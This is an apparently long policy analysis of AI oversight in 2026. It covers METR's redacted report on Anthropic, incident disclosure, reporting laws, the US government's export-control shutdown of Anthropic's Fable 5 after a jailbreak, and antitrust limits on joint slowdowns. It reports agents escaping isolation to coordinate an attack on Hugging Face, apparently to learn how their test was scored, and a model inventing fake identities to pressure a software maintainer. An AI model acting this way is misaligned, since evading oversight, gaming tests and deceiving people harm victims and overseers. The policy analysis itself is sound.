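Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the cuts covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

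A calculation by Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, shows what outsiders lose without access to it. Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. To double total progress without faster growth in computing power, methods would have to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods used to contribute two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter about equally in finding better methods, so the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods. Given the uncertainty about how much faster methods must improve, labour would have to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.

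A government would want to know where Anthropic falls in that range, because the higher figures mean AI is already doing much more of the research. The answer depends on how fast methods have been improving, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on that.

METR's earlier work suggests that what a developer hides depends on the subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, nothing METR had to leave out was important to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company gets faster helps rivals build better models, whereas evidence that its agents might misbehave is embarrassing but doesn't help them. Competition therefore leads developers to hide the information a government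 would need for pacing more thoroughly than they hide information about accidents. Such secrecy can also undermine voluntary restraint, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms stop pacing if they can hide their progress for long enough.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also a safety argument. If one developer published its methods while its rivals kept theirs secret, the rivals would catch up and the race would get closer. But a developer could share its methods with a government without publishing them.

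On November 27 the British House of Commons committee on business and trade asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. In the company's reply of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) refused to provide either the full text or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a response with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne recognized the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition with their peers before public safety.

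Byrne has the better argument about publication, though confidentiality is never certain. The more people hold a secret document, the more chances there are to steal it. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A legislature's committee office is probably not better defended than METR. A secure reading room would lower the risk, but Anthropic's letter doesn't offer one.

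### Who learned what about the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI had the records of what the agents did and wrote during the break-in. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its own side, but it would not have learned from that why the agents were attacking.

Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents of its own in late July. On July 28 METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should be able to answer after such events, and the access they might need. The list read partly as a request for that access, because nobody outside the companies had a right to it.

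Congress began with letters on August 10, when 51 House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for an explanation and called for hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. As members of the minority party, they couldn't issue subpoenas by themselves. Both companies replied with some information, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on September 2, Rep. Greg Casar complains that neither answer met the standard set in the letters.

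By then the best independent account had come from METR, which OpenAI had given access. METR's brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Even Amodei, the chief executive of a rival developer, relied on METR's findings, linking to them in September when he called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective".

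METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on September 30, at least two months after the break-in. Government agencies did not use compulsory powers until later. On October 26, the Federal Trade Commission demanded that Anthropic executives testify in a widening inquiry into AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

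So information passed from OpenAI to METR, a nonprofit, and then to legislators and the public. This happened fairly quickly by the standards of industrial accidents, because OpenAI allowed it. If the company had refused METR, Congress would have had only a press statement and a disappointing reply to a letter. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Hugging Face was a victim and had its own evidence. If an accident stayed within one company's network, there would be no outside victim to complain.

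In another incident, Bot Mutiny reports, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting harmful code. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running the test, so it could make its own inquiries, which turned up no evidence of real-world harm.

### Testing agreements and the people to carry them out

The US government's main channel for testing models before release is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's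 plans for AI. All five agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research.

These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a result can leave. They are also centered on the release of models, and a company can use a model internally for months before it has a product to submit. The agreements announced in May don't require companies to disclose their training methods or rate of progress, and Meta wasn't among the companies named. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the testing works because the administration has refused to release information on the newer federal framework that builds on that testing.

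CAISI is small for the job. Congress allotted up to $10 million to set up the institute in 2024, and Anthropic now spends $10 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours. Figures published later for CAISI's funding are of the same order, and outside estimates put its staff at a few dozen.

By its own account, Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the country's public supercomputers. That makes it the best equipped body of its kind. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is probably more than the American government has given its testing centre in total.

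The comparison with Anthropic's total spending overstates the problem somewhat, because testing a model costs far less than training it, and the companies supply the model. But some dangerous abilities appear only when an agent works for days with a lot of computing power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. A tester limited to short runs may report in good faith that a model can't do something it does every day inside the company.

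Hiring is the other constraint. The people best able to evaluate a frontier model are mostly people who could build one, and developers can offer them shares. Officials who come from the industry may also not be welcome. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who directed CAISI before Chris Fall, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### What the law makes developers report

Three laws require developers to give governments some information without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused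 to sign.

| Rule | Who receives the reports | Deadline for serious incidents | Internal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely as in California |
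| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Notice when a model reaches a computing threshold; a full report when it goes on the market |

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on the way a law defines an incident. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

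Nobody was hurt in the July incident, and the damage was small. It happened during a hacking test that OpenAI hadn't designed to see whether the agents would escape. A lawyer could argue either side of whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. Even if OpenAI did report it, outsiders couldn't request a copy, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

Europe's code would fit better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the European rules apply mainly to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model that a company is still testing in California.

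California's quarterly summary is the most direct source a government has on internal models, but the developer writes it from its own assessments. Such a summary can omit important doubts. The public text of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below 2 and left out the private text's acknowledgement that it might well be above 2. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but a true statement that leaves out the developer's doubts would be hard to punish. In Europe the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission gained the power to impose it only in August 2026.

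None of these rules directly requires developers to report how fast their models are improving and why, which is what METR tried to measure. The European code comes closest, since it requires companies to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk.

### Employees who speak up

Employees know about internal models long before any official does. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading developers published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

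SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices such a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have been protected since August 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would create a federal protection in the United States.

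These laws help most when a company is breaking a rule or hiding a danger. They are less useful for disclosing the ordinary facts a government would need to pace development. An Anthropic researcher who saw in July that progress had doubled would have had no violation to report, and speaking publicly would have given away trade secrets. After the share offering, many employees also own stock whose price could fall if they spoke.

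### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer should admit a team of embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Embedded evaluators could read the discussion of a failed experiment on the day it fails and ask why a planned safety test disappeared from the schedule, while a visiting tester sees what the company has prepared for the visit.

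Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and called for a law to require them. The White House Accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic give some idea of the terms a developer will accept voluntarily. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but it gave more access than METR had expected. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the lack of unrestricted access to internal systems among the main limitations of METR's assessment.

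Amodei cites banking as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, under an arrangement that differs from METR's in almost every legal respect. Examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see any of a bank's books. The law keeps what they learn confidential, so a bank can't refuse them a document because a competitor might read it. Banks pay for much of this through fees to the regulator, and can't choose a cheaper or friendlier regulator for a particular inspection. Senior examiners must usually wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

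Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but didn't pay it. METR reports to the public and not to a regulator, so it can't pass on what Anthropic has redacted, even to a government that promises to keep it secret. An embedded evaluator on METR's terms learns more of what the developer knows, but the government learns only what the developer allows the evaluator to publish.

Critics worry that evaluators who depend on a company will judge it too leniently, and METR's situation gives them some grounds. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All of these companies have given it access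 and free use of their models, and it could not easily do its work if they stopped.

METR's record so far is better than this would suggest. In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than ever, so METR doesn't seem to have suffered for its criticism.

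The November estimate is a weaker test of independence because METR was confirming something the company had already said. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research. It is more worrying that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so METR could only report that it hadn't seen the division. Under a pacing rule, that division is one of the first things an inspector would need to see.

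A legal right of access would deal with refusals of that kind, but it wouldn't remove every form of dependence. In 2009, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised, even though the examiners had legal authority and the banks couldn't dismiss them.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic, but even a much larger team can miss problems. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, and they learned from press reports about the derivatives trades that eventually lost the bank more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left data on those trades out of its regular reports.

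## What happened when the US government stepped in

The US government began to restrain frontier AI in June 2026, long before it had closed the knowledge gap. Congress had passed no law for this, so officials used an executive order, an export-control letter and private requests.

### The June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. President Trump was due to sign an order about such models on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR describes the order he signed on June 2 as a scaled-back version.

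Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose trusted partners who would get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so officials might see a model well over a month before the public does.

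The order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

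### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards to stop the public from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it had invested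 at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

According to Anthropic's side, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

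Within about nine hours of giving the company that 90-minute deadline, the government had removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). One letter could also cut off every user because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Officials could not have recalled an open-weight model this way, since anyone who had downloaded it would still have a copy.

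The letter limited only who could use the two models. Anthropic could keep training new ones, and its American employees could keep using Fable and Mythos in their research.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about almost everything that led up to the letter. The table draws on Axios, Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

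| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How serious the jailbreak was | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Sacks | It turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known |
| What happened before the letter | Officials spent hours asking for a fix or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
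| Why only Anthropic's models | No other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos | Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws |

The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that an older Claude model, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders took a similar view. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

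Still, a jailbreak that reveals little can be a sign that a worse one is possible, and the model behind these safeguards was exceptionally good at cyberattacks. Officials had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

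The two sides had also been fighting since February over military contracts. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute was related to the export controls.

### How the controls ended

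Talks stalled within days. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The eventual terms were more modest. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

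In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

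The new filter partly supports the administration's case by showing that Anthropic could close the gap in under three weeks, though 90 minutes would not have been enough. Kessler told Congress that the June 12 letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself, a job he assigned to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI might have thought so and still worried about the one gap, but the government hasn't published an evaluation showing this.

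### Was using Fable an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter would also have covered, for example, a Canadian nurse working in Seattle.

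The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce didn't yet have this power.

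The government could reply that access amounts to a slow transfer of technology, because foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but Commerce's rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

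Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory at least plausible. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, so Commerce could perhaps regulate answers that contain them. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

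Anthropic objected publicly to the order but complied the same evening. The letter threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so a long court case would have been a bad way to get its product back. The government's power in those weeks therefore depended less on whether the order was lawful than on whether Anthropic would risk defying it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

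### What an order against one company does to the race

During the shutdown, businesses that used Fable could switch to an older Claude model or buy from OpenAI. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order gave OpenAI an advantage and did little for security, because GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capability. In British government tests, however, an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network more often than GPT-5.5, which succeeded once in ten attempts. The order may therefore have removed some danger, but less than it would have if Anthropic had been the only developer with such a model.

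The shutdown seems to have done Anthropic little lasting commercial damage. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion shortly before it, and the company's share offering in November implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. But the order lasted only 18 days. If it had lasted six months, customers would have had time to rebuild their products around a rival's model and sign contracts for it, and the rival could have spent the extra revenue on speeding up its own AI development.

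The way the order came about also changes companies' incentives to share information with the government. Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, which shows that companies familiar with a developer's products can help narrow the knowledge gap. But some of those companies are also competitors, and they have now seen that a few calls can take another company's best product off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their own models.

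The shutdown affected customers abroad without warning. French and British politicians responded by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres that their own countries control. If they succeed, more frontier developers will be outside the reach of American law, and more governments will have to agree on any common rule.

### OpenAI's turn

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a general launch but was following a government request. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

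The 13-day delay makes it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats it as evidence of an industry-wide policy. The delay also meant that the government was holding back both leading developers at once for a few days, which reduced the advantage either could gain while the other waited.

The government still treated the two companies differently. It sent Anthropic a legal order with a threat of penalties after Anthropic's launch, while it sent OpenAI a request before OpenAI's launch. The free-market think tank R Street, in *The Fable Fiasco*, objects to applying export controls selectively to a company the administration dislikes. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first. That rule would be consistent if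 companies knew how officials measured that level.

No law required OpenAI to comply when it did, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

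### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the voluntary testing framework to developers at the White House on August 4. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

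Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials, with no single agency in charge, will review them for up to 30 days. During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. This would restrict internal use, which the June letter barely addressed, but only late in the model's development.

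The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This could help smaller developers, many of which publish their weights, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. They also complain that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private. Nolan notes that the exclusion seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American framework would have little influence over those companies anyway.

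The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its cyberattack tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision or the way to contest one.

Secret criteria cause trouble even when officials apply them fairly. Suppose officials hold one company's model for 25 days and its rival's for five. The first model may be more dangerous, but neither the company nor the public can check. If the company has quarrelled with the administration, many people will blame the quarrel for the longer delay. Competitors also can't tell which precautions lead to a shorter wait, so they learn little about safety from the delay.

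### Why one analyst calls it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the state's permission to sell something and faces punishment for selling without it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the United States now has the equivalent for frontier AI. The administration decides what standards the most capable models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner argues that several steps together created the system, and that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat behind every later request.

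Lutnick's description fits this reading. When the controls ended, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Critics who want less regulation than Conner use similar language. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it really created an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of R Street called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

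The threat appears real. By the administration's account, Amodei refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable, and the letter followed within hours. But developers have less protection than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally state the criteria and allow appeals. The public also has less protection, because a later administration could drop the arrangement without changing any law. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to write that power into law, subject to court review.

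### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, according to a *New York Times* report described in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The request applied to research, which neither the June letter nor the delay of GPT-5.6 had limited. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

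The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) followed on December 5 and announced no pause. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These measures addressed part of the agency's apparent concern, but the companies chose them themselves.

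*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The case for a pause is strongest if OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of everyone else, since defenders could then use the time to replace weak encryption. But they would need research to know what to replace and with what. If a foreign developer is only a few months behind, it could find the next weakness first while the two American companies pause.

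The US government has tried to contain cryptography before. Cody recounts that in the 1990s officials classified strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program had spread abroad. They found that they couldn't contain published mathematics, so by 1996 they had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls. The companies' unpublished findings are easier to keep secret until someone else makes the same discovery.

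Whether a company agrees to a request also depends on what it would have to give up. In June, OpenAI gave up less than two weeks of general sales of one product, and the government could plausibly have blocked the launch if the company had refused. The NSA was asking for a pause in a whole field of research, and the reported request didn't cover Google DeepMind or any Chinese developer. Export rules would also be an awkward way to stop American researchers from working on mathematics inside an American company. The agency therefore needed the companies' goodwill, including their willingness to report what they found. Developers have less reason to report future findings if they expect the agency to respond by asking them to stop their research.

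## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Developers wouldn't need a government to set a common rule if they could agree on one themselves. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, mostly stops them because its main purpose is to prevent rivals from agreeing not to compete. In September, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate, but he warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals.

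### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. If three bakeries shared a flour-testing laboratory, a court would ask whether their customers gained or lost, but it would condemn an agreement between them to bake 20% less bread regardless of their reasons.

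The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, and executives who join a cartel risk up to ten years in prison.

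A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so a company that slows down alone doesn't commit one, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because it expects the other to, could therefore be lawful. But companies have to be careful about how they encourage each other. In 2006 the FTC settled a case accusing Valassis, a coupon publisher, of using an investor call to invite its only rival to end a price war.

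The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit technical development, which is close to what pacing means. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, so competitors who exchange confidential plans may break the rule even if nobody promises anything.

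Article 101 also has an exception, which companies must prove they meet. The agreement has to promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. Safety arguments are therefore more likely to succeed than under the American per se rule, though a slowdown by all the leading developers might fail the last condition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 101 applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so a U.S. antitrust waiver wouldn't protect them there.

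### From shared research to a shared speed limit

The legal risk of an agreement depends mainly on how much it limits what each developer can make and sell.

| Agreement | Example | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing safety research | Two developers exchange methods for detecting deceptive models | Low, if they leave out prices, launch dates and product plans |
| Common test standards | Developers use the same test for help with biological weapons | Low to moderate; higher if the standard shuts out rivals or stops anyone from exceeding it |
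| Joint release conditions | Nobody releases a model until it passes the test | High, because the agreement can keep products off the market |
| Shared limit on speed | Nobody more than doubles its training compute in a year | Highest; an American court might treat it as a limit on output and illegal per se |

Developers already share some safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly that year, each running its own safety tests on the other's public models.

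Even this kind of sharing has limits. American companies accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes testimony by the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. SpaceXAI and smaller developers aren't members of the forum.

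Even modest joint release conditions could pose an antitrust risk. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were each willing to give the government 90 days with a new model, instead of the 30 in the June executive order, but only if the other did too. According to Just Security, antitrust fears would probably stop them from agreeing to this, even though it would give officials more time with both models.

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have investigated the danger and put precautions in place. Felstead compares four versions:

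- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

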